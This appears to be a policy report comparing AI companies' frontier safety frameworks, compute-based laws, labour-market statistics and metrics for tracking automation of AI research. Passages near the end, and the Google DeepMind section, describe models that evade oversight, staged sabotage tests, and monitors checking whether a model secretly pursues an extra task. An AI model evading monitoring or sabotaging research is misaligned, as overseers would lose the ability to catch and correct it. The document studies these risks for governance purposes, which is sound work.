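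This is a demanding standard. If computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which ordinarily takes three years. Automation would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Making researchers twice as productive might fall well short, since doubling the input to research needn't double the progress. Anthropic (2026) explains in the change log on its website that readers could have taken an earlier version of the policy to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, so in April it specified the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.

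The acceleration test fits the gradual picture because it counts partial automation of any tasks, and the evidence accumulates from one model to the next. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A sudden leap would leave little time for such comparisons.

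Version 3.4 also settled what happens if AI does much of the research but overall progress doesn't speed up. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, and AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain is two years of threefold gains, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there is good reason to expect a steady trend. That is reasonable while the two effects balance. But if the other factors stopped getting worse, or if models took over the last few tasks that needed people, progress could accelerate quickly at a company already dependent on AI, and the acceleration test would not have detected that dependence.

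Anthropic can act on what it expects, so the test can be met before acceleration shows up in the data. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company declared the threshold met in November 2026 because of its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. Forecasting can gain time, but outsiders will find a forecast harder to check than a measurement.

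How far capability can move between measurements depends on the same figures. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. The figures below apply the growth rates from Anthropic's example to the gaps between reports.

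| | Ordinary pace (9 times a year) | Doubled pace (81 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute over three months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Growth in effective compute over six months | 3 times | 9 times |
| Time to use up a sixfold safety margin | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

The first version of the policy set the sixfold margin, calling for that much extra scaling between a tested model and a dangerous one. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, because its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. The company thought the risk minimal as long as "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and it dropped the number. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

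Both decisions are sensible if models improve smoothly and at a steady pace. By August 2026 the company was less sure that they would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI.

The policy is weaker on readiness than it was. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace. For models past the automated-research threshold, it now plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its own AI development, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.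 It recommends that the whole industry secure itself against the strongest state-backed attackers, but doesn't commit to doing so alone. It promises to delay development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it clearly leads its competitors. The policy therefore doesn't require the strongest safeguards to be ready when the trigger fires, so the full time needed to put them in place has to come out of the warning period.

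Anthropic seems to accept that judging models one at a time leaves a gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company planned a separate policy on the pace of AI development in an October roadmap.

### OpenAI's leading and lagging indicators

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels of concern, High and Critical, for each area of risk. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a replacement was on the way. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity.

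For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security controls. It chose this level as an early milestone because the safety and security work needed at the Critical level takes a long time, and much of it should be complete by the time a model reaches that level. On the gradual picture, this milestone gives OpenAI time to respond, but it would give very little if models went from modest assistance to full automation in a single generation.

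A model reaches Critical if it can carry out AI research fully automatically. OpenAI gives two ways to recognise this:

- The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist.
- The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, with that pace lasting several months.

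The leading indicator fits the threshold picture because it concerns one system and could appear before research has sped up at all. It would miss an acceleration that came from many good but unexceptional systems working alongside people. The lagging indicator would detect that acceleration, but late. If "several months" means four, developers will have made about four generations' worth of progress before the condition is met. It also requires much faster progress than Anthropic does. Using the figures in Anthropic's example, progress at five times the ordinary rate would multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000, in a year. OpenAI requires only one of the two indicators, so each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

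OpenAI's answer on readiness is much stronger than Anthropic's. When a model reaches Critical for self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also plans to start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold. A sudden jump would then delay OpenAI's development, as long as its tests detected it.

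OpenAI's testing depends on what it deploys and follows no fixed schedule. The rules also cover significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI may also test a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest severe risk, so a jump that nobody forecast could go unnoticed until deployment.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a September 2026 proposal from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. This rule would depend less on noticing warning signs, because developers would have to make the case for safety whether or not one had appeared. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would put this into practice.

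### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, again separates acceleration from replacement. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can fully do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

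Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires the speed-up to have happened already, with no equivalent of Anthropic's "or expect". The company recommends stronger security for the automation level than for the acceleration level, which makes sense if acceleration comes first, as it does on the gradual picture. If automation instead caused the acceleration, the company might need its strongest protections without an earlier, milder stage in which to prepare them.

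Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to a critical level. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below that level, in case a model would otherwise cross it between assessments. The company may test more often or move the alert thresholds if AI progresses too quickly for the existing safety buffer. This directly addresses how far capability can move between measurements, but the framework sets no minimum buffer, in months or in effective compute.

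Google DeepMind must assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It also assesses earlier versions "as appropriate" and can use its own records of how fast its research is going. Even so, a model could help with research inside the company for months before the required assessment. The company must review the remaining risk before high-risk internal deployment of a model it knows has reached a research level, but it requires these deployment safeguards only for using the model, not for developing it further.

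Since April 2026 the framework has also included lower "tracked" levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Reaching that level leads to periodic assessments that take internal use into account. In a post about the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development. Both measures should help on the gradual picture, because models would spend some time at the lower level.

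These three policies are more specific than some. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies and found that nine had provisions on how often to test and eight had conditions for halting development. If a policy has no testing schedule, nobody can calculate how much capability might change between tests.

### Training compute and the law

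Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI. All three laws use training compute to help decide which models they cover. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in California and New York, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

A developer can estimate training computation before training begins, so the signal comes early and is hard to dispute. But it measures the size of a training run, and the link between size and ability keeps changing. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take only 10²⁵ in about two years. A model with that ability would then fall below the American threshold. Counting training computation also leaves out what people gain by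 running many copies of a model or letting it work longer on each problem.

Compute thresholds aren't clearly based on either picture of automation. They are based on the assumption that danger comes from large training runs. They are used more to determine who has duties than when to raise an alarm, so most of the warning has to come from the duties themselves.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, including the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the thresholds used under the law depend on which picture the company assumes. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Gradual job losses would not qualify,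 however large they became, and neither would a doubling of AI progress by itself.

California's law requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's example, effective compute would triple between quarterly summaries. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the danger has usually appeared by then. None of these duties requires a company to stop development when a model crosses a threshold.

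New York's legislature passed a firmer bill in 2025, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including in its coverage of internal use. The act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

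The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. This forecasts part of the warning time, and California has no such requirement. Such estimates are most reliable when capability follows a trend, so they suit the gradual picture, but a company that expected a jump could still give a wide range of dates.

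The code covers a model throughout its development, but the AI Act generally applies only to models that a company places on the EU market. A model on its way to release is therefore covered while the company is still building it. A model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside the law, even if it is the company's most capable. Companies must update their reports on the most capable models on the market at least every six months. At the doubled pace, effective compute could grow ninefold in that time.

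### The commitments compared

Most of the classifications below are inferences from the wording. "Partly stated" means the company itself has described the signal as early or late, or has explained where the signal falls in a sequence.

| Instrument | Signal | Assumed picture | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: weapons, cyber and persuasion tripwires | What one model enables its users to do | Threshold (inference) | Harm from many partial abilities |
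| Karnofsky: AI research tripwire | Replacement of research teams, or much faster progress | Threshold for replacement, gradual for acceleration (inference) | A jump that the available tests fail to predict |
| Anthropic: replacement | Models could do all research staff's work at up to five times the cost | Threshold (inference) | Rapid progress while people still do part of the research |
| Anthropic: acceleration | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to | Gradual (inference) | An unforeseen leap; dependence on AI while overall progress stays steady |
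| OpenAI: High self-improvement | AI help equal to an engineer for every researcher | Gradual (partly stated) | A jump to Critical before security work is complete |
| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research agent | Threshold (partly stated) | Acceleration from weaker systems working with people |
| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | Fivefold speed for several months | Gradual (partly stated) | Several generations of progress before it fires |
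| Google DeepMind: automation level | A model can do any capability research team's work | Threshold (inference) | Rapid progress before full automation |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration level | Progress has already sped up substantially | Gradual (inference) | Danger that arrives before the company confirms the speed-up |
| Compute thresholds | Operations used in training | Neither clearly (inference) | Efficient smaller models; many copies running at once |
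| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Companies' own thresholds, and incident reports | Whichever the company assumes (inference) | Harm that builds up without a single large incident |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers, with forecasts of when models will exceed them | Mostly gradual (inference) | Unforecast jumps; models kept purely for internal research |

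## Choosing economic signals

Gradual job losses would not trigger most company commitments, so a government that wants to prepare for such losses has to watch the economy. The ideal signal would move early, reach officials quickly, respond to AI rather than to interest rates or trade disputes, and give some notice if AI's effects arrived suddenly. No existing statistic does all of this, but some come much closer than others.

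### Young workers in exposed jobs

Companies can stop recruiting juniors long before they dismiss anyone, so hiring of young people should fall before unemployment rises. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in the records of the US payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how far language models could take over their tasks.

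Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%.

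The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months. Young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, so the shortfall came from reduced hiring. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

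Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that young people's employment had grown 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but they don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Allowing for remote work reduced it to 15 points, and allowing for the share of workers with degrees reduced it to 9. The effect of education is hard to interpret, since graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI or because AI is good at what universities teach. Employment in the two groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

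Remote work is a serious rival to AI as an explanation for rising youth unemployment. Dobson's *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (2026) reports research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentives to hire young people. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same jobs tend to suit both remote work and automation. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) uses French figures to link the two, reporting that the more a job lends itself to remote work, the easier it is to automate.

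One advantage of the young workers' gap as a signal is that it can be reported quickly. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) was published on 12 August with figures for June, and monthly updates are promised. The earlier estimates of warning time allowed six months for reporting. Payroll records could cut that to about six weeks, but they can't shorten the time companies take to adopt AI.

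A trigger based on this gap would need to specify the formula as well as the threshold. The first version of the study reported a 13% decline because it adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. The study's current, simpler method gives 15% for the same month. A legal trigger set at 15% would therefore have been met under the current method but not the earlier one, even though what had happened to young workers was the same.

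The gap might move even on the threshold picture. Managers who expect a drop-in remote worker within two years may leave junior posts empty now, to avoid training people they won't need. That would give officials an early signal, but it would reflect managers' beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

### Evidence from France and Canada

French data show a similar fall in hiring without a fall in total employment. In *Generative AI*, a post for the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that the drop amounts to 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at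 other firms. A trigger based on layoffs or headcount would therefore have missed the drop in hiring.

In a euro-area survey analysed by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. Companies' public explanations for job cuts are less useful. According to DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, some companies blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. A government that counted "AI layoffs" would rely on companies that have reason to prefer a fashionable explanation.

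Canadian employment trends are harder to attribute to AI. In the Statistics Canada paper *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study of youth hiring found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

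The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting jobs highly exposed to AI, while workers in those jobs were no more likely than others to lose or leave them. This resembles the American pattern, except that in Canada the increase began in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

A Canadian trigger based on youth employment alone would probably have fired for the wrong reason. A better measure would compare young people in jobs exposed to AI with young people in other jobs, and with older colleagues in the same occupations. If all young workers struggle, the cause is probably broader than AI. If experienced workers in exposed jobs also start to fall behind, AI may be replacing people whose skills used to protect them.

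### Vacancies, pay and labour's share of income

Job advertisements appear before anyone is hired, so vacancies should be an even earlier signal than employment, but they are also noisier. Canadian vacancies fell from about 986,000 in mid-2022 to 495,000 at the end of 2025, according to C.D. Howe Institute figures in HCAMag's *Employers’ hiring practice not meeting young Canadians’ job search habits*. They fell most steeply for jobs requiring only a high-school diploma, many of which are in shops and restaurants, where a language model can do little of the work. The decline also began before ChatGPT existed.

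Generative AI also leads employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling, according to a 2025 study by Wiles and Horton that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Advertised vacancies could therefore rise while hiring falls, so a trigger should use actual hires where payroll records allow it.

The American labor market has so far adjusted to AI through employment rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Average pay can even rise because firms employ fewer young people. Suppose a firm employs three senior workers on $100,000 and one junior on $50,000, for an average of $87,500. If the junior leaves and the firm doesn't hire a replacement, the average rises by 14% to $100,000, although nobody has had a raise. A wage trigger should therefore track pay for the same kind of worker in the same job. Even then, it would probably fire late, since wages rise through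 much of the transition in Korinek and Suh's model.

Labour's share of income, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, can change when employment figures do not. In Restrepo's model of the long-run economy, everyone may still have a job while labour's share shrinks towards zero. But the share can also fall while workers' income rises. If national income rises from 100 to 120 and workers' income rises from 60 to 63, workers gain 5% but their share falls from 60% to 52.5%. Profits, rents and trade also affect the share, and statisticians revise it. It is better suited to deciding how to tax and distribute income over a decade than to serving as a warning.

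### Why faster work may not raise output

Measures of what workers produce often move much earlier than measures of what customers receive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

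The difference is easier to understand once one considers everything that goes into a release. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code, test it with the rest of the product and approve it. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which coding takes 36. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, which is an increase of 180%, those 36 hours become 13. The release now takes 77 hours, so the team can produce 1.3 times as many. (The 36 hours is simply the figure that reproduces the two results, not a measurement.)

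If AI then wrote all the code instantly, each release would still take 64 hours, and the team could produce at most 1.56 times as many as before. Review, testing and approval would be the weak links, in Jones's sense, and extra code may slow releases by giving reviewers more to read. On the threshold picture, as with Infante's translators, the hours people still spend on each release would give better warning than the number of releases.

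The connection weakens again between releases and GDP. A program that few people download adds little to output, and a free one may barely count toward GDP. Competition can also lead companies to pass savings on to customers as lower prices, so a company's revenue may not grow even when it produces more.

US productivity has nevertheless improved. BNP Paribas estimates that output per worker outside farming and government grew 2.2% a year from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, twice the historical trend. AI may account for some of this, but few companies had reorganised their work around it by early 2023. Many companies still see no benefit. In an early 2026 survey of French firms with at least 20 employees, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 31% of those using generative AI had already seen productivity gains.

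Officials can learn more from figures for a single industry. Insee (2026), the French statistics agency, reports that employment in computer programming has turned down over two years in both the United States and France, while the value the industry adds has been rising. A recession would normally reduce both, so automation is a more plausible cause when an exposed industry's output rises and its employment falls, though companies could also be moving work abroad. This combination would be a better trigger than either figure alone.

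GDP is the weakest candidate signal for isolating the effects of AI automation. Building a data centre adds to GDP before its computers have replaced any workers, so a construction boom could look like the start of automation. If investors then lost confidence, GDP growth might fall while AI models kept improving.

### AI company revenue

Revenue is more closely tied to AI than any of the measures above. Customers pay for AI when they start using it, usually before the results appear in productivity figures. Revenue has also followed capability closely. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score, and so far the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If that relation held exactly, each point would mean about 17% more revenue. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, which corresponds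 to revenue growing roughly tenfold a year.

That pace cannot last long, since three more years of it would multiply revenue by a thousand. The relation could also break without any change in the models. Competition could force prices down, so that customers use more AI and pay less for it. A developer could raise its profit margin, sell to a new group of customers, or increase revenue by devoting more of its chips to serving customers.

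A company may instead keep its best model and its chips for itself because the model is very useful for research, and this choice matters more for safety. The company's revenue would then grow more slowly just as its research accelerated, so the danger would appear to be receding if judged by a revenue trigger. On the threshold picture, revenue would jump once the company sold a drop-in worker, but it might not change while the company used one only internally.

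| Signal | What it detects | Delay | How well it isolates AI | Would it move before a jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap among young workers | Reduced hiring into exposed jobs | About six weeks with payroll data | Fairly well, but education and remote work confuse it | Possibly, if managers hold back hiring |
| Junior vacancies | Employers' advertised plans | Short | Poorly | Possibly, for the same reason |
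| Wages | Changes in the value of human work | Months, and the fall may come late | Poorly | Probably not |
| Labour's share of income | Income moving from workers to owners | Months, with revisions | Poorly | Probably not |
| Productivity | More output per worker | Months, with revisions | Poorly nationally, better within one industry | Little |
| GDP | Total output, including data-centre construction | Months, with revisions | Poorly | Little |
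| AI company revenue | Customers' spending on AI | About a quarter, if the company publishes it | Well for AI use, poorly for job losses | Only if customers are already buying |

### Why early job losses may look ordinary

Even a signal that perfectly isolates AI's effects may not show what kind of change is under way. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that the gradual and threshold pictures of automation may both be right, one after the other.

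In Leicht's first phase, AI agents are better than people at some narrow kinds of work, such as parts of software engineering. People manage the agents, do the tasks the agents can't, or move to other fields. Some workers lose out, but cheaper software increases demand for software, and the technology creates new jobs. Total employment holds up, much as it did during earlier waves of automation.

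The second phase begins when agents no longer need people for any task in the fields where they work, and are good at so many fields that displaced workers have few others to move into. A software engineer who had become the manager of a team of agents would then lose that job too. People could still find work by accepting low enough wages, but the cost of running agents would keep falling, and wages can fall only so far before people can't live on them.

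Anyone warning about the second phase may therefore lack credibility. Employment is stable and the economy is growing during the first phase, so people who predicted mass displacement appear to have been wrong, and politicians may stop listening to them shortly before it begins. Leicht therefore supports ordinary help for displaced workers in the first phase, both to reduce hardship and to calm the political climate, which would make larger reforms easier later.

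Leicht guesses that about five years will separate the phases, because AI developers will struggle to train agents for work that is hard to define or score, and because political opposition will slow adoption. The estimate also depends on AI progress not accelerating too sharply. If automated research compressed several years of progress into one or two, the second phase could begin before governments had finished studying the first. But if there is a gap of any length, several years of stable employment would be weak evidence against a later jump.

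A trigger for the second phase therefore needs to measure whether displaced workers can still find other work. Officials could track how long people leaving exposed occupations take to find jobs, and whether those jobs pay as well as their old ones. On the gradual picture, both measures should worsen slowly as AI enters more fields. On the threshold picture, they might look good until shortly before the jump, because most other fields would still need people.

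Leicht also wants more detailed official statistics and more openness from AI companies. He complained that Anthropic's published usage data covered chatbots but left out companies that build the models into their own systems, where much of the automation happens. Anthropic has since added some of this use, but AI companies still decide what to publish. Official data is also limited. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) notes that the main US government survey covers only whether businesses use AI, not how much or for what. Tawil suggests combining usage data with figures on wages and hiring, and calls on researchers to set thresholds that would justify stronger action.

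A workshop in Brussels in June 2026 tried to decide what Europe should measure. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, report that the economists, civil servants and campaigners who attended gave top priority to four indicators:

- changes in junior job vacancies
- exposure to AI and adoption of it, by occupation
- changes in the structure of firms that result from AI
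- labour's share of GDP

The participants acknowledged that these signals vary greatly in reliability. Junior vacancies respond quickly, while labour's share of income responds slowly. But vacancies can also collapse for reasons other than AI, as they did in Canada. Exposure shows only where AI could have an effect, and people often mistake it for a forecast of job losses. Changes in firms may be the best way to distinguish Leicht's two phases, because in the second phase a company with almost no staff could produce as much as a large competitor. These changes are also the hardest to measure, and no agency yet publishes a standard figure.

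Current figures on adoption rely on businesses and workers to report their own use, and better figures would have to come from AI companies. These companies have an interest in making adoption look inevitable, so Goodger and Wierzbicka propose that the law give researchers access to the underlying data.

### The Sahm rule and slow displacement

Once officials have chosen a statistic, they need a rule for when it should trigger a response. The economist Claudia Sahm designed the best-known rule for unemployment to detect recessions early. It is met when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous year. The second condition in Senator Bennet's proposal is essentially the same rule.

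The Sahm rule is good at catching sudden rises in unemployment but can miss slow ones completely. Suppose unemployment starts at 4% and rises steadily by 0.4 points a year. The lowest three-month average in the previous year is always the one from twelve months earlier, so the current average is always 0.4 points above it, short of the 0.5 points needed to trigger the rule. Unemployment could double to 8% over ten years without triggering it.

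This speed seems realistic, judging by the young workers' gap. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Employment in those groups ended up 21 points below where it would have been had it kept pace. The gap therefore amounts to about 1.2% of all employees (10% × 57% × 21%). If AI caused all of it, and every missing worker was unemployed rather than studying or working elsewhere, unemployment would have risen by about 1.2 points in a little over three and a half years. That is a third of a point a year, too slow to trigger the Sahm rule, and the true effect is probably smaller.

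A longer comparison period would help. Suppose the rule fired when the average was a full point above its lowest value in the previous five years. With unemployment rising by 0.4 points a year from a stable 4%, it would fire after two and a half years. The rule would still catch a sudden jump, but it would also stay on long after an ordinary recession.

### Extended benefits and the look-back test

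The existing US rules for extending unemployment benefits have a different weakness. Under a test that many states can choose to use, the three-month average unemployment rate must be at least 6.5% and at least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years. The second condition, called the look-back test, directs help to states where unemployment has recently risen, but it can also end that help while unemployment is still high.

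The effect on slow displacement follows from a short calculation. Suppose unemployment is now u per cent and has been rising by r points a year. Two years ago it was u − 2r, so the look-back test requires:

u ≥ 1.1 × (u − 2r), which simplifies to u ≤ 22r

If unemployment rises by 0.4 percentage points a year, the state passes the look-back test only while the rate is at or below 8.8%. If the rate started at 4%, extended benefits would begin after a little over six years, when it reached 6.5%, and end after twelve years, even though unemployment was still rising. If unemployment rose by less than about 0.3 points a year, benefits would never begin, because the state would start failing the test before the rate reached 6.5%.

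The table compares this slow rise with a jump from 4% to 9% in one month, after which unemployment stays at 9%.

| Rule | Rise of 0.4 points a year | Jump from 4% to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Never fires | Fires in the first month and stops after a little over a year |
| Extended benefits with look-back | Begin after about six years, end after twelve | Begin in the second month, end after a little over two years |

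In the jump scenario, benefits end because unemployment has been 9% for two years and is no longer at least 10% higher than before. Similarly, many states lost extended benefits in 2012 while unemployment was still high after the 2008 financial crisis, even though Congress had temporarily let them look back three years instead of two. If AI displaced workers permanently, the look-back test would end benefits even though the lost jobs had not returned.

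A trigger based only on the level of unemployment avoids this problem, but the level chosen strongly affects when it acts. If unemployment rose 0.4 points a year from 4%, the House bill's tax rates would start to increase after about two and a half years, while the Senate bill's longer benefits would start after more than eleven. The Bennet proposal would act after nearly four years, when average unemployment reached 5.5%, because either a high level or a recent rise is enough to trigger it. That design handles slow displacement and sudden jumps better than a rule that requires both conditions.

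Some states' benefits depend instead on the insured unemployment rate, which counts people claiming unemployment insurance. This measure is particularly poor at detecting the effects seen so far, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim, and so aren't counted when companies stop hiring them. Even the ordinary unemployment rate leaves out graduates who give up looking for work or return to university.

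On the threshold picture, changing the formula can reduce the delay to a month or two after a jump, but it can't provide warning before one.

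## Choosing signals from inside AI companies

Economic statistics can't give advance warning of a sudden jump, so a government worried about one has to look at the companies building the models. The most useful signal is probably the share of these companies' own research that AI does. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, call this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

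Chan and colleagues think that companies may well automate AI research before most other work. Nearly all of it happens on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. The first company to automate it gains a large advantage. AI companies also know the work already and have detailed records of it, whereas they would have to learn about insurance before automating insurance claims. Success is harder to measure in some parts of research, such as deciding what to study, and people may keep doing those for longer.

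Outsiders could easily miss automation inside AI companies, because companies use their new systems internally first. Internal use produces no customer contract or bill, and the company may be hiring more researchers at the same time. Existing reporting laws don't help much, because they either cover internal research poorly or don't say which figures a company must report.

### Fourteen things to measure

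Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics. The table sorts them by what they capture.

| What the metrics capture | Metrics | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Companies and outside testers |
| Use | Staff surveys; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; what AI may do without approval | Companies |
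| Speed of progress | Fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Companies, with some outside estimates |
| Oversight | Staged sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work; real attempts to subvert research | Mostly companies, though outsiders run some tests for misalignment |
| Allocation of resources | Number and performance of researchers; division of computing power; computing's share of research spending | Companies, with rough outside estimates of staff and computing |

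Tests of ability are the best candidates for early warning, because a model must be able to do research before a company can hand research over to it. Most existing tests cover software engineering, and few cover choosing and ranking ideas. Comparing AI alone with people working with AI could be especially useful on the threshold picture, because once people no longer improve the results across many kinds of research task, the company has much less reason to keep them involved. These experiments are expensive, however, and the results depend on how skilled the people are.

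Usage metrics show what has already changed. For example, time-tracking software could show researchers moving from writing code to checking AI's work. A list of AI permissions is easier to keep, and it leaves a dated record when a company makes a change such as no longer requiring a person to approve each training run. But the written rule may differ from practice if the person was already approving every request without reading it.

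A company can measure the speed of progress by tracking how much computing power it needs to reach the same test score. If it needs half as much as a year ago, efficiency has doubled. This measures the result that matters for acceleration, regardless of which tasks AI did. But it doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement or whether the best achievable score has risen.

The oversight metrics measure whether people can still catch mistakes and sabotage. In a staged test, a company tells a model to sabotage an experiment and counts how often its monitoring system detects the sabotage. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which one model checked whether another was secretly pursuing an extra task. Detection depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a company that scores well against this year's agents may score worse after it upgrades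 them. Chan, Padarath and their co-authors would worry most about combinations of changes, such as AI playing a larger role in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work become more common.

Figures on resources are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on research staff, computing makes up 80% of the total. Doubling the computing budget to train a bigger model would raise that share to 89% without automating any research. Headcount can also mislead, because a company may keep hiring researchers until shortly before it no longer needs them, much as wages can rise sharply late in Korinek and Suh's model.

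Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag, and that progress may be far from proportional to automation. The threshold picture could apply within a single company. If setting the direction of research were the last bottleneck, automating it would barely change the metrics but could speed up research dramatically.

Much of the most informative data is also commercially sensitive. Competitors can learn about a company's strategy from a breakdown of its computing power, and in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing how much they use for initial training. Governments could collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals would protect companies' secrets, but they could hide one company pulling far ahead of the rest.

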